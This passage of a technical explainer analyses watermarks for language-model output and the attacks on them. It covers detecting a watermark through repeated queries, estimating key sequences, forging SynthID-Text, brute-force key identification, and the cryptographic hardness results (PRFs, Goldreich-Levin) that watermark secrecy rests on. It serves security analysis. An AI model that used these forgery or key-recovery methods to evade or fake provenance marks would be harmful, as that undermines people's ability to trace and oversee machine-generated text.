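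The detector counts how many of the bits assigned to a text's tokens are 1. In the weather example, the winning word has a 1 for the first round 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. For the 31st round, the figure is below 51% because almost all the remaining candidates are the same word, so the bits have little effect on which word wins.

### What a second output reveals

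Write $P_K(x)$ for the probability that the marked model produces output $x$ with key $K$, and $P(x)$ for the unmarked model's probability. Being distortion-free means that the average of $P_K(x)$ over all keys is $P(x)$. If an attacker requests two outputs under the same key, the probability that both are $x$ is the average of the square:

$$\mathbb{E}_K\left[P_K(x)^2\right] = P(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_K\left(P_K(x)\right)$$

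The unmarked model would produce $x$ twice with probability $P(x)^2$. The additional term is the variance, which measures how much the probability of $x$ depends on the key.

Under Aaronson's rule, "grey" has a probability of 1 with half of all keys and 0 with the other half. Its average probability is 50%, the same as without the watermark, but its variance is 0.25. Two outputs with the same key and context always agree, so the chance of seeing "grey" twice is 50% instead of 25%, and the same is true of "overcast".

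The tournament is almost as predictable. When two words are equally likely, applying its formula 31 times gives one of them nearly all the probability under most keys. The table gives the chance that two outputs agree on such a choice after the same context. For the key sequence, it gives the chance that two responses to the same prompt agree on such a choice at the same point.

| Method | Chance that two outputs agree |
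|---|---|
| No watermark | 50% |
| Key sequence with 256 elements | 50.2% |
| SynthID-Text, one round | 56% |
| SynthID-Text, 31 rounds | about 98% |
| Aaronson's rule | 100% |

Quality tests usually miss this correlation because they judge outputs one at a time. Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind found no significant difference between users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked Gemini responses. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested SynthID-Text in its distortion-free form on two open models with 500 open-ended prompts, and on prose the effect stayed within every limit the paper had set. The test used one marked response and two unmarked ones for each prompt, but revealing the correlation would have required a second marked response.

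Users notice when a model repeats an answer, so designers have put some randomness back. *TextSeal* (2026) alternates between two keys. In the weather example, two outputs would agree 75% of the time if the generator picked one of two keys at random for each choice. OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, has an "entropy budget" that sets how much of the choice stays random. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), this reduces repetition but also makes the watermark harder to detect. This is expected, because the detector looks for the same dependence on the key that makes two outputs agree.

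SynthID-Text has another remedy, called repeated-context masking. The generator stores the contexts it has already used and, when one recurs, samples the next token without the watermark. If the stored contexts cover $K$ responses, those responses together have exactly the unmarked distribution, on average over keys. This would stop an attacker who collects no more than $K$ responses. But if they covered everything a popular service generates in a day, common phrases would carry the mark only the first time they appeared that day.

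### Collisions in a key sequence

The key sequence does much better in the table because two responses rarely start at the same offset. But an attacker can keep sending queries until two responses do. Twenty queries form $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs, and with 256 possible offsets, each pair matches with probability 1/256. The expected number of matching pairs is $190/256 \approx 0.74$, and the chance of at least one match is about 53%. After 50 queries, that chance is over 99%. If all the queries used the same prompt, the two responses in each matching pair are identical, however long they are.

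Lengthening the list increases the detector's work faster than it increases the number of queries an attacker needs. With a list of a million elements, an attacker needs only about 1,200 queries for an even chance of a collision, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of queries. If the list is made 100 times as long, the attacker needs 10 times as many queries, but the detector does 100 times as much work.

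Responses can also share part of the list without starting at the same place. With a list of 256 elements, two 100-token responses share at least one element 78% of the time. Responses that overlap this way depend on some of the same secret numbers, even though they won't look alike, and an attacker can combine what each one reveals.

### Estimating the key sequence

Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues (2025) use this to estimate the list itself in *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models*, an early version of *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*. They simplify the problem by dividing the vocabulary into two groups and recording only which group each token comes from, so a response becomes a string of zeros and ones.

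Suppose the attacker wants the list's 17th number, $\xi$. In one response, the model's probability of a 0 at that position was 0.3 and the output was 1, so $\xi$ must be above 0.3. In another, the probability was 0.7 and the output was 0, so $\xi$ is at most 0.7. The attacker estimates $\xi$ as the midpoint, 0.5, and each further response can narrow the interval.

The interval shrinks quickly as responses accumulate. Reynolds and colleagues simulated the case where both the secret numbers and the model's probabilities are uniformly random. In that setting, $n$ responses leave an interval averaging $2/(n+2)$ wide, which is 0.2 for 8 responses and 0.04 for 48.

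If the attacker doesn't know the offsets, the bounds from different responses don't line up. Reynolds and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program that chooses an offset for each response along with the bounds. Another version can ignore a set number of altered responses. If more than that number are altered, collecting more responses doesn't necessarily improve the estimate.

They then tested the attack on OPT-125M, a very small language model, with 100 prompts and a list of 256 numbers. Strings written with the true list became detectable after about 20 binary tokens, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked strings. Forgeries written with the estimated list also needed about 20. When the attacker's data had 5% corruption, the forgeries needed more than 45.

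This is real key recovery, since the list is all that the generator and the detector share, but the experiment is a long way from an attack on a commercial service:

- With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each element of the list for the exponential rule contains 50,000 numbers. A list of 256 elements then has 12.8 million, and Reynolds and colleagues leave the full vocabulary to future work.
- The attacker has to know which tokens are in each group and the exact probabilities the model gave them. Anyone can compute these for an open model such as OPT-125M, but for a closed model they would have to be guessed from another model, and a wrong guess produces a false bound.
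- The test of unknown offsets used a shift of 2, while the real scheme can start at any of 256 positions.

Only the second of these obstacles depends on the operator keeping something other than the key secret. A longer list also makes the attack more expensive, though not by much. Seeing each element of a million-element list 48 times takes 60,000 responses of 800 tokens, which would cost about $84 at the prices Jovanović and colleagues paid. The attacker would still have to solve a much larger optimisation problem.

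The same reasoning applies to Aaronson's rule, but an attacker learns less. The attacker can write prompts that end in the same four tokens but differ earlier, so that the probabilities of "grey" and "overcast" change while their secret numbers stay the same. The point at which the choice switches from one word to the other shows how the two numbers compare. But the PRF generates new numbers for each four-token context, so the attacker has to start again for each one, and the seed stays secret.

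### Testing for a watermark from outside

An attacker who only wants to know whether a model has a watermark can repeat a prompt and compare the responses. If a response contains 20 fair two-way choices, an unmarked model has about one chance in a million of writing it again, while a model using Aaronson's rule with a fixed key writes it every time. For watermarks that use a key sequence, one of the black-box tests of Gloaguen and colleagues counts the different responses to a repeated prompt. A sequence of 256 elements allows at most 256 different responses, so a thousand repetitions would produce about 251, where an unmarked model might produce nearly a thousand.

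Identical responses don't prove that there is a watermark, because the service may store its answers or always choose the most likely token. The attacker can rule out stored answers by changing the beginning of the prompt and keeping the last few tokens. To rule out an ordinary preference for the word "grey", they can change the last few tokens instead. That preference will mostly remain, while one caused by a watermark will switch about half the time. The same approach should work against SynthID-Text with 31 rounds, unless masking covers the attacker's earlier queries.

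None of these tests recovers a key, a list or a usable part of the marking rule. But they reveal which kind of scheme is in use, which helps an attacker choose the next attack. Carmona and colleagues note that a few queries can identify even an undisclosed scheme.

### Forging SynthID-Text

Under Aaronson's rule or a long tournament, one marked text reveals which word won after each context it contains. A forger who copies that word along with the four tokens before it also copies the evidence of the watermark. This takes one occurrence of the context, whereas learning a red-green list took about 50 for a likely word. But four-token contexts seldom recur, so the forger can rarely use what they learn.

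Carmona and colleagues tried three attacks on SynthID-Text, and none did much better than the 5% that their detector accepts by accident.

| Attack | Marked texts | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words after each context | 200 | 5–6% |
| Distillation | 10,000 | 5–9% |
| The 2024 attack of Jovanović and colleagues | 5,000–12,000 | 6–9% |

*DITTO* (2025) reports the opposite. It also trains a model on marked outputs, and its forgeries passed the SynthID-Text detector about as well as genuine marked text, though neither this attack nor the one by Carmona and colleagues recovers the key. A distilled model can pick up the watermark even though it is distortion-free, because the training texts all come from one key, and under one key the probabilities after a given context do change. The attack's strength is adjustable, and the paper found no clear loss of quality from raising it.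 Carmona and colleagues used a fine-tuned copy of the model, and if they didn't amplify what it had learned, this could explain part of the difference.

The version of SynthID-Text that Carmona and colleagues tested may not have been distortion-free in practice. A distortion-free watermark shouldn't, on average, raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text. With OPT-1.3B, their SynthID-Text raised it by 15.1 points, while no other watermark in the comparison raised it by more than 5.3. They point out that the versions Anthropic and OpenAI use aren't public.

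Even if Carmona and colleagues' low forgery rates are accurate, they may result from the long context rather than the lack of distortion. The same counting attack also failed against their red-green watermark, which distorts the model's probabilities, when it used a four-token context, but often succeeded when it used a one-token context. Running SynthID-Text with a one-token context would separate the two explanations, but they didn't test this.

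## Could any reused key stay secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power?

The attacks so far look for patterns in marked text, and they work poorly when the relevant contexts rarely recur. An attacker with unlimited computing power can instead try every possible key, running the published detector with each one on all the outputs they have collected. If the key is short and the detector is reliable, a handful of outputs are usually enough to identify the true key.

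No real attacker has unlimited computing power. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a billion computers that each tested a trillion keys per second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. But the argument shows that an operator who reuses a key can hope only for secrecy that depends on the limits of an attacker's computing power.

### Trying every key

Suppose the key has $k$ bits and the detector has a false-positive rate of $a$. Zhao and colleagues define this rate over random keys: for any fixed text, the detector flags it under at most a fraction $a$ of them. A wrong key had no influence on the collected outputs, so it accepts any one of them with probability at most $a$. If its verdicts on different outputs are independent, it accepts all $N$ outputs with probability at most $a^N$, and the number of wrong keys that survive is at most about

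$$2^k \times a^N.$$

The true key also survives, provided that it always accepts. (This calculation and the others below are worked here unless they name a source.)

With a 128-bit key and a false-positive rate of one in a million, each output eliminates all but a millionth of the remaining wrong keys. About 340 wrong keys remain after six outputs, and the chance that any remain after seven is about one in 3,000.

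| False-positive rate | Outputs needed, 128-bit key | Outputs needed, 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 39 |
| 3 in 100,000 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 7 | 13 |
| $2^{-128}$ | 2 | 3 |

The table gives the number of outputs at which the expected number of wrong keys falls below one. A stricter detector exposes the key after fewer outputs, and the strictest one here, which meets Mantri and Wang's soundness requirement, exposes it after two. A longer key helps little, since going from 128 to 256 bits squares the number of possible keys but only about doubles the number of outputs needed.

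An attacker who uses scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts needs even less text. In the original red-green experiments, about 80% of tokens in marked text were green. Under a wrong key, each token is green with probability one half, so the chance that at least 80% of $T$ tokens are green is at most $2^{-0.278T}$. (The 0.278 is one bit minus the entropy of an 80:20 choice.) This bound falls to $2^{-128}$ at about 460 tokens, so three 200-token responses are enough to single out the true key.

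### When the assumptions fail

A real detector sometimes misses genuine output. If it misses one in ten, the true key accepts all seven outputs only 48% of the time, so an attacker who requires all seven to pass will often discard it. The attacker can avoid this by collecting 20 outputs and keeping every key that accepts at least 10. They then keep the true key more than 99.9999% of the time, and the expected number of wrong keys is far below one trillionth.

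Verdicts on different outputs aren't fully independent either, because common phrases recur across texts. As a result, more wrong keys survive than the formula predicts. The attacker can reduce the problem by requesting texts on different subjects and counting each repeated phrase only once across the collection.

A scheme's false-positive rate can be one in a million even if one key in a million accepts every text. In such a scheme, $3.4 \times 10^{32}$ wrong keys will accept every output the attacker collects, however many there are. This doesn't protect the operator, because the attacker can also calculate how likely each key was to produce those outputs, and accepting every text doesn't raise a key's likelihood.

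### Unicity distance

Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, developed the theory behind this kind of argument for ciphers. An attacker who tries every key on a short coded message will find many that turn it into sensible English. As the message gets longer, fewer wrong keys produce anything sensible. The unicity distance is roughly the length at which only one key remains:

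$$U = \frac{H(K)}{D}$$

Here $H(K)$ is the entropy of the key, which is $k$ bits if all keys are equally likely, and $D$ is the redundancy of the language per letter. A random letter has 4.7 bits of entropy. English has 1.2 to 1.5 bits per letter, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington (2008), and the difference is its redundancy. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has a key of about 88 bits. With the 3.4 bits of redundancy per letter used in University of Virginia lecture notes (2001), about 26 letters are enough to determine the key.

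An attacker trying every key on a cipher can reject those that don't decrypt the message into sensible English. With a watermark, the attacker can reject keys for which the detector doesn't accept the output. If a wrong key passes this test with probability $a$, each watermarked output gives the attacker $\log_2(1/a)$ bits of information about the key, or 19.9 bits when $a$ is one in a million. Identifying a 128-bit key therefore takes seven outputs, since 128 divided by 19.9 is 6.4.

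According to the Virginia notes, unicity distance doesn't measure how much material a practical attack needs. That amount can be far larger. Jovanović and colleagues collected 30,000 responses and learned a usable part of the marking rule, but they came no closer to finding the seed, even though seven responses would have been enough in principle to determine it.

### How much each output reveals

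Mutual information measures what one quantity reveals about another. For a key $K$ and an output $X$, it is

$$I(K;X) = H(K) - H(K \mid X),$$

where $H(K \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the key that remains after seeing the output. If the mutual information is zero, the output reveals nothing about the key, even to an unlimited attacker.

If a watermark detector works, each output must reveal some information about the key. Suppose the detector always accepts an output when given the key that produced it, but accepts it with a randomly chosen key at most a fraction $a$ of the time. The mutual information between the key and the output is then at least $\log_2(1/a)$, which is 19.9 bits when $a$ is one in a million. If the detector also misses one genuine output in ten, the minimum is still about 17.5 bits. These bounds hold for any watermark design and don't require the detector's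 verdicts to be independent.

An output can reveal much more about the key than the minimum, but never more than the output's own entropy. In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study an operator who gives each user a separate key and later wants to identify which user produced a text. They prove that, for distortion-free watermarks, identifying one of $M$ users takes about $\log_2 M / h$ tokens, where $h$ is the entropy per token in bits. The result assumes that the text is unedited and that the examiner knows the model's probabilities and the list of keys.

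An attacker who can try every possible key has much the same task as an operator identifying one user among $2^{128}$. At one bit of entropy per token, about 128 tokens would identify the key, and limiting the chance of picking a wrong key to one in a million would take another 20. So this attacker can learn a distortion-free watermark's key from a single paragraph, which is less text than the red-green watermark in the example above requires. Under Aaronson's rule, for instance, the key, the prompt and the model together determine the whole response, so every token that could plausibly have been different helps to eliminate wrong keys.

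Li, Gao and colleagues also found that counting the expected number of surviving keys can overstate how much text is needed. Suppose a model gives the same stock refusal once in every thousand responses and otherwise writes long, varied text. A refusal fits a thousandth of all keys, so the average number of wrong keys that fit a response is about $3.4 \times 10^{32}$, even though 999 responses in 1,000 fit only the true key. Their decoder avoids this problem by naming a user only when the text is improbable enough. In tests on GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5, the simple count overestimated the required length by a factor of about 1.6.

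A version of the argument based on mutual information doesn't need to assume that verdicts are independent. Together, the outputs can reveal at most the 128 bits in the key. If the attacker always draws prompts in the same way, the 10,000th output adds at most 0.0128 bits to what the earlier ones revealed. An attacker who has seen those earlier outputs can pick a key at random, weighting each key by how likely it was to produce them. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how well any test can separate two distributions, then implies that a detector using the chosen key will accept the next marked output at least 93% of the time, if the true key always does. It will flag unmarked text no more often than the operator's own detector. The attacker must know the model and the prompts to calculate the weights, but doesn't have to find the exact key.

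This agrees with an impossibility result by Christ, Gunn and Zamir. Zhao and colleagues explain in their survey that no watermark can be undetectable to an attacker with unlimited computing power, so they define undetectability only for efficient attackers.

People who hide secret messages in images face a similar problem. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, describe a "square root law" for imperfect hiding methods: someone who sends 100 times as many images can safely hide only about 10 times as much in total. Each image must therefore carry less as the number grows. A watermarking operator can't thin out the mark in this way, because the detector has to recognise each output by itself. (For images, an attacker may also be able to estimate the hidden pattern directly from many marked copies.)

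### Exceptions that help less than they seem to

A reused key could stay secret if it marks very few outputs. If the attacker can use only yes-or-no verdicts, six outputs leave about 340 wrong keys alongside the true one. With the full text, the attacker may need fewer outputs to identify the key, as the red-green example showed.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) considers an attacker who sees a single marked text and may query the unmarked model without limit. That text contains no evidence of a watermark if the scheme is perfectly distortion-free, but a scheme with a short seed can't be perfectly distortion-free for a long text. With a 128-bit seed, Aaronson's rule can produce at most $2^{128}$ different responses to a prompt. If the unmarked model has $2^{300}$ equally likely responses, an unmarked response has at most a $2^{-172}$ chance of matching any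 seed. An attacker with unlimited computing power who finds a matching seed can therefore be practically certain that the text is marked.

**Keys as long as the marked material.** Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't break the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a random key bit that is never reused. Its unicity distance is infinite because the key grows as fast as the message.

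*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (2023) analyses a watermark in a similar idealised form. The operator draws each output together with a secret set of texts that the detector will flag, and sends that set to the detector. According to the paper, an operator would in practice generate both from a secret key with pseudorandom functions. The operator then doesn't have to send new secrets for every output, but the watermark is no longer protected against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

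The list of random numbers in the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues could give this protection if the generator never reused an element. The obstacle is again the detector's workload, which grows with the list. Storage wouldn't be the problem, since the secret bits for a million 800-token responses could fit in 100 megabytes at one bit of entropy per token. The full scheme uses many more random numbers per token, however. Accidental matches wouldn't be a serious problem either, since checking 800 million starting points requires only about 30 extra bits of evidence in the text.

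If several keys produce the same watermark, an attacker can't tell which one the operator used, but doesn't need to know. Suppose an operator uses a million-bit seed to choose one fixed green list from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Choosing the list takes only 50,000 yes-or-no choices, one per token, so an enormous number of seeds produce the same list. No amount of marked text can reveal which seed the operator used, but an attacker can learn the list without it. The same applies when a program accepts a 128-bit key but uses only half the bits. Two keys can also agree on every context the attacker has collected so far but differ elsewhere. The attacker then has a correct rule for the collected contexts and needs more text for the others.

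### What computational hardness has to do

Cryptographers call a system information-theoretically secure if it resists an attacker with unlimited computing power. A computationally secure system may reveal enough information to determine the secret, but no efficient attacker can compute the secret from that information. A watermark with a short, reused key and a reliable detector can only be computationally secure.

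With a context of one token, the red-green watermark's marking rule is a table of 2.5 billion entries, each red or green. If the operator computes the table from a 128-bit seed, about 460 tokens determine it completely. If the operator instead chose every entry independently at random and stored the table, unlimited computing power would help much less, because the entries for one context would reveal nothing about those for another. At $\delta = 2$, each token would reveal less than one bit about the table on average, so learning all of it would take more than 2.5 billion tokens. That is over a hundred times as much text as Jovanović and colleagues collected, although their attack succeeded without learning the whole table.

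A pseudorandom function is supposed to make that shortcut useless to an efficient attacker. The table generated from the short seed should look random to the attacker, leaving only counting or other attacks that would also work against a truly random table. Each extra bit in the seed doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the operator. Lengthening the seed therefore helps the operator much more than it does in the information-theoretic setting, where an extra bit barely increases the number of outputs the attacker needs.

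Nobody has proved that any function meets the definition of a pseudorandom function. Such a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is itself an unsolved problem. Roughly, P equals NP if a computer can efficiently find every answer that it can efficiently check. A watermark's detector lets an attacker check a guessed key quickly, so if P were equal to NP and the solving method were fast enough in practice, finding a working key would be easy. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough to show that keys are safe, because it might show only that some instances of a problem are hard, while a watermark needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. Operators therefore have to rely on functions such as AES, which cryptographers have tried to break for a quarter of a century without finding a practical attack on the full cipher.

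## What does a hard-core bit guarantee about a partly revealed secret?

A few pages of marked text usually contain enough information to determine the seed, so its secrecy depends on the belief that nobody can compute the whole seed in a reasonable time. Even if that belief is correct, an attacker might be able to compute half of the seed, or guess a single bit somewhat better than by tossing a coin. Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that when a whole secret is hard to recover, the parity of a randomly chosen selection of its bits is also hard to guess much better than by chance. The same is not guaranteed for any particular bit chosen in advance.

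### One-way functions can publish half their input

A function $f$ is one-way if it is easy to compute and infeasible to invert on a random input. Goldreich, in *Three XOR-Lemmas*, counts an attacker $A$ as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length $n$. The function is one-way if, for every such attacker, every polynomial $p$ and all sufficiently large $n$,

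$$\Pr\left[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\right] < \frac{1}{p(n)},$$

where $x$ is a uniformly random string of $n$ bits. The attacker wins by finding any input that gives the right output, even if it isn't $x$. The definition describes what happens as $n$ grows, so on its own it promises nothing about a key of 128 bits.

As with PRFs, nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but there are many candidates. *A Pseudorandom Generator from any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) lists multiplying two large random primes, raising a number to a power modulo a large prime, and several problems from coding theory. In a watermark, $f$ could be the function that turns a seed into the PRF's values on a fixed list of contexts.

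Now take a one-way function $f$ and define a new function on inputs twice as long:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = (f(x_1), x_2)$$

The function $g$ is one-way even though it publishes half of its input. Anyone who could invert $g$ could also invert $f$, by attaching a random $x_2$ to the output $f(x_1)$, inverting the pair and keeping the first half of the result. So even if recovering an entire 256-bit seed is provably infeasible, 128 of its bits may be public.

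No single choice of bit $b(x)$, not even the XOR of all the input bits, stays hidden under every one-way function. (XOR, written $\oplus$, adds bits modulo 2, so it gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1.) If $f$ is one-way, so is the function that outputs $f(x)$ together with $b(x)$, even though it reveals $b(x)$ completely. An attacker who has only $f(x)$ could guess $b(x)$ and be right half the time, so an inverter for the longer output could be used to invert $f$ at least half as often.

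A hard-core bit of $f$ is a bit $b(x)$ that is easy to compute from $x$ but that no efficient attacker can guess from $f(x)$ noticeably better than by a coin toss:

$$\Pr\left[A(f(x)) = b(x)\right] < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{p(n)}$$

As with a watermark's seed, this secrecy is only computational: if $f(x)$ determines $x$, it also determines $b(x)$.

### The Goldreich-Levin theorem

The first hard-core bits were for particular functions. Blum and Micali found one for exponentiation modulo a prime in 1982, and others followed for RSA. Yao's construction works with general one-way permutations. It cuts a long input into many short pieces and applies the function to each. With Yao's proportions, an input of 10,000 bits becomes 1,000 pieces of 10 bits, and an attacker can invert each piece by trying 1,024 possibilities. Goldreich and Levin (1989) pointed out this weakness in *A Hard-Core Predicate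 for all One-Way Functions* and removed it by adding a random string.

The string $r$ has the same length as $x$ and works as a mask: wherever $r$ has a 1, it selects the corresponding bit of $x$. The hard-core bit is the parity of the selected bits,

$$\langle x, r\rangle = x_1r_1 \oplus x_2r_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_nr_n.$$

The Goldreich–Levin theorem holds for every one-way function $f$. If $x$ and a public mask $r$ are random, no efficient attacker who sees $f(x)$ and $r$ can guess the parity of the bits of $x$ selected by $r$ noticeably better than chance. A badly designed $f$ may reveal the parity under some particular mask, but a random $r$ will almost never be that mask.

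The proof shows how to turn a program that guesses the parity, called a predictor, into one that finds $x$. If finding $x$ is infeasible, such a predictor can't exist.

### Turning a predictor into the key

Start with a predictor that is always right. Flipping bit $i$ of the mask adds $x_i$ to the selection or removes it, so the parity changes exactly when $x_i = 1$. Write $e_i$ for the string with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

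$$\langle x, r\rangle \oplus \langle x, r \oplus e_i\rangle = x_i.$$

Suppose the key is 101 and the attacker picks the mask 110. The mask selects the first two bits of the key, 1 and 0. Their XOR is 1, so the predictor outputs 1.

- Flipping the mask's first bit gives 010, and the answer is 0. The answers differ, so $x_1 = 1$.
- Flipping the second gives 100, and the answer is 1. The answers agree, so $x_2 = 0$.
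- Flipping the third gives 111, and the answer is 0. The answers differ, so $x_3 = 1$.

The attacker can recover three bits with four questions, and would need 129 for a 128-bit key. Asking about the masks 100, 010 and 001 directly would take one question fewer, but a predictor that is right on almost every mask could still be wrong on exactly those three, as *The Goldreich-Levin Theorem*, an unsigned lecture note, points out. The attacker uses random masks to avoid this problem.

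Next, suppose the predictor is right on 90% of masks. Each of $r$ and $r \oplus e_i$ is a random mask on its own, so each answer is wrong 10% of the time, and both are right at least 80% of the time. The attacker repeats the test with fresh random masks and takes a majority vote for each bit. With 45 masks, the chance of a wrong majority is at most $0.8^{45}$, or about 1 in 23,000. The attacker can use the same 45 masks for every position, so recovering a 128-bit key takes 5,805 questions and succeeds more than 99% of the time.

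This works as long as the predictor is right more than three quarters of the time. At exactly three quarters, the two error rates of 25% can add up to 50%, and the votes then carry no information. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the predictor may always be wrong on the same masks. The table shows a predictor for the key 101 that is wrong whenever the mask begins with 11.

| Mask | True parity for 101 | Predictor's answer | Parity for 001 | Parity for 111 |
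|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The predictor's answers match the true key on six of the eight masks, but they also match the keys 001 and 111 on six, so no method could pick the true key from these answers alone. The best an attacker can do is list the candidates and test each one by computing $f$ and comparing the result with the known $f(x)$.

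### A predictor that is barely better than a coin

Let the predictor be right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, so that its advantage is $\varepsilon$. Combining two of its answers roughly doubles the error rate, so the attacker needs a way to use only one answer per vote. In the proof below, which Goldreich credits to Charles Rackoff, the attacker guesses the parity under $r$ and queries the predictor only on $r \oplus e_i$. Kalai (2025) calls this starting idea "ridiculous" in *Lecture 5*, from an MIT cryptography course, since the attacker needed the predictor to guess parities in the first place. The attacker also needs thousands of votes, and the chance of guessing thousands of parities correctly is negligible.

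The attacker can guess a few parities and compute the others from them. If the attacker knows the parities under masks $s_1$ and $s_2$, the XOR of those parities is the parity under the mask $s_1 \oplus s_2$. Combining three masks in this way gives seven, and combining 20 gives 1,048,575.

1. The attacker draws $\ell$ random masks and guesses the parity of the unknown key under each.
2. They XOR the masks in every non-empty subset, which gives $2^\ell - 1$ combined masks, and XOR the guesses in the same way. If the $\ell$ guesses are right, the parities for all the combined masks are right too.
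3. For each combined mask $r$ and each position $i$, they ask the predictor about $r \oplus e_i$. The XOR of its answer with the computed parity for $r$ is one vote on $x_i$.
4. The majority vote for each position gives a candidate key.
5. They do this for all $2^\ell$ possible sets of guesses and keep a candidate whose $f$-value is the right one.

One of the $2^\ell$ sets of guesses must be correct, so the attacker can try them all instead of relying on a lucky guess. The queries to the predictor don't depend on the guesses, so the attacker makes them once and reuses the answers for every set.

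The combined masks aren't independent, since $s_1$ and $s_2$ together determine $s_1 \oplus s_2$. They are pairwise independent, however: knowing any one of them tells the attacker nothing about any other one. This is enough for the variance of the number of correct votes to equal the sum of the individual variances, as it would with full independence. With $m$ votes, the expected number of correct ones is $m(\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon)$ and the variance is at most $m/4$. The majority is wrong only if the number falls $m\varepsilon$ or more below what is expected, and Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of that:

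$$\Pr[\text{wrong majority}] \le \frac{m/4}{(m\varepsilon)^2} = \frac{1}{4m\varepsilon^2}$$

All $n$ positions are correct with probability at least one half if $m \ge n/(2\varepsilon^2)$. The attack therefore takes about $n^2/(2\varepsilon^2)$ questions and produces about $n/(2\varepsilon^2)$ candidates.

For a 128-bit key and a predictor that is right 51% of the time, 640,000 votes per bit are enough. Rounding the number of starting masks up to 20 gives about a million votes per bit, 134 million questions to the predictor and a million candidate keys. With these numbers, the attack succeeds at least 69% of the time. Counting the votes separately for each of the million sets of guesses would take over $10^{14}$ steps, but Goldreich describes a shortcut that uses the regular pattern of the subsets to reduce the work to under three billion additions, which a laptop can do in seconds.

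Most of the million candidates are wrong guesses that the attack has to try, and far fewer keys match a given predictor. A counting argument in the 1989 paper implies that at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ keys, whatever their length, can agree with the predictor's answers on a fraction $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ of all masks. The maximum is 2,500 keys at 51% agreement and four at the table's 75%.

A predictor that is right 52% of the time on average over keys and masks might be useless for most keys and excellent for a few. It must still be right at least 51% of the time for at least 1% of keys, by an averaging argument. The attack works on those keys, which is enough to contradict the assumption that $f$ is one-way.

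### How much protection this gives at 128 bits

The same argument gives a lower bound on a predictor's running time. Suppose the fastest way to invert $f$ takes $2^{128}$ steps, and a predictor is right 51% of the time for every key. The attack inverts $f$ by querying this predictor about $2^{27}$ times, so each query must take at least about $2^{101}$ steps, which is far too many to be feasible.

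The guarantee weakens quickly for smaller advantages, because the number of questions grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. At an advantage of $2^{-40}$, the attack needs $2^{93}$ questions, so the theorem rules out only predictors that take fewer than $2^{35}$ steps, or a few seconds of computation. Below an advantage of about $2^{-57}$, it rules out no predictors. The proof doesn't show that such predictors exist, but what it can guarantee for a 128-bit secret falls well short of Mantri and Wang's standard for a PRF, which is an advantage of at most $2^{-128}$.

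There isn't much room for a better proof. In *Query complexity lower bounds for local list-decoding and hard-core predicates*, Ron-Zewi, Shaltiel and Varma (2024) treat the list of parities under all $2^n$ masks as an error-correcting code, the Hadamard code, and the predictor as a badly damaged copy of it. They prove that when $\varepsilon$ isn't too small, recovering a bit of the message takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ questions with any code, even if the list of candidates is enormous. For smaller $\varepsilon$ their lower bound is weaker, at roughly $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

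They also consider functions that an efficient attacker can invert only with a tiny probability, such as $2^{-\sqrt{n}}$. They show that no proof can establish that the hard-core bit is correspondingly harder to guess if it treats the predictor as a black box, using only its answers. The smallest advantage such a proof can rule out depends on the attacker's computing time, and it doesn't shrink when inversion is less likely to succeed.

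### Several bits at once, and other kinds of leak

An operator may want more than one hidden bit. Goldreich describes a way to get $k$ of them using a random string of $2n$ bits. A window of length $n$ slides along the string, and the bits in the window at each of $k$ positions serve as a mask that selects which bits of the secret go into one parity. The $k$ parities together should look like $k$ coin tosses to an efficient attacker.

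The guarantee weakens with each additional bit. If a test can distinguish the $k$ parities from coin tosses with a gap of $\delta$ between its acceptance rates, a predictor can guess the XOR of a random subset of them, but only with an average advantage of $\delta/(2^k - 1)$. With 20 bits and a gap of 10%, the advantage is about one in ten million, and using this predictor to recover a 128-bit key takes about $10^{18}$ questions. The theorem therefore covers only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the function's security, which Goldreich and Levin define roughly as the effort needed to break it.

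A one-way function with security $s$ can't be guaranteed to hide more than $\log_2 s$ bits, because it may scramble only that many of its input bits and leave the others public. If it scrambles 128 bits of a 1,000-bit input and leaves the other 872 public, nobody can extract more than 128 unpredictable bits from that input.

The theorem also holds for an attacker who knows more than $f(x)$. Let $z$ be everything the attacker knows about the secret, including $f(x)$ and any leaked bits or hardware measurements. If no efficient attacker can find $x$ from $z$ with more than negligible probability, then no efficient attacker can guess $\langle x, r\rangle$ from $z$ and a fresh random mask $r$ noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof barely changes, because the predictor takes $z$ as input instead of $f(x)$.

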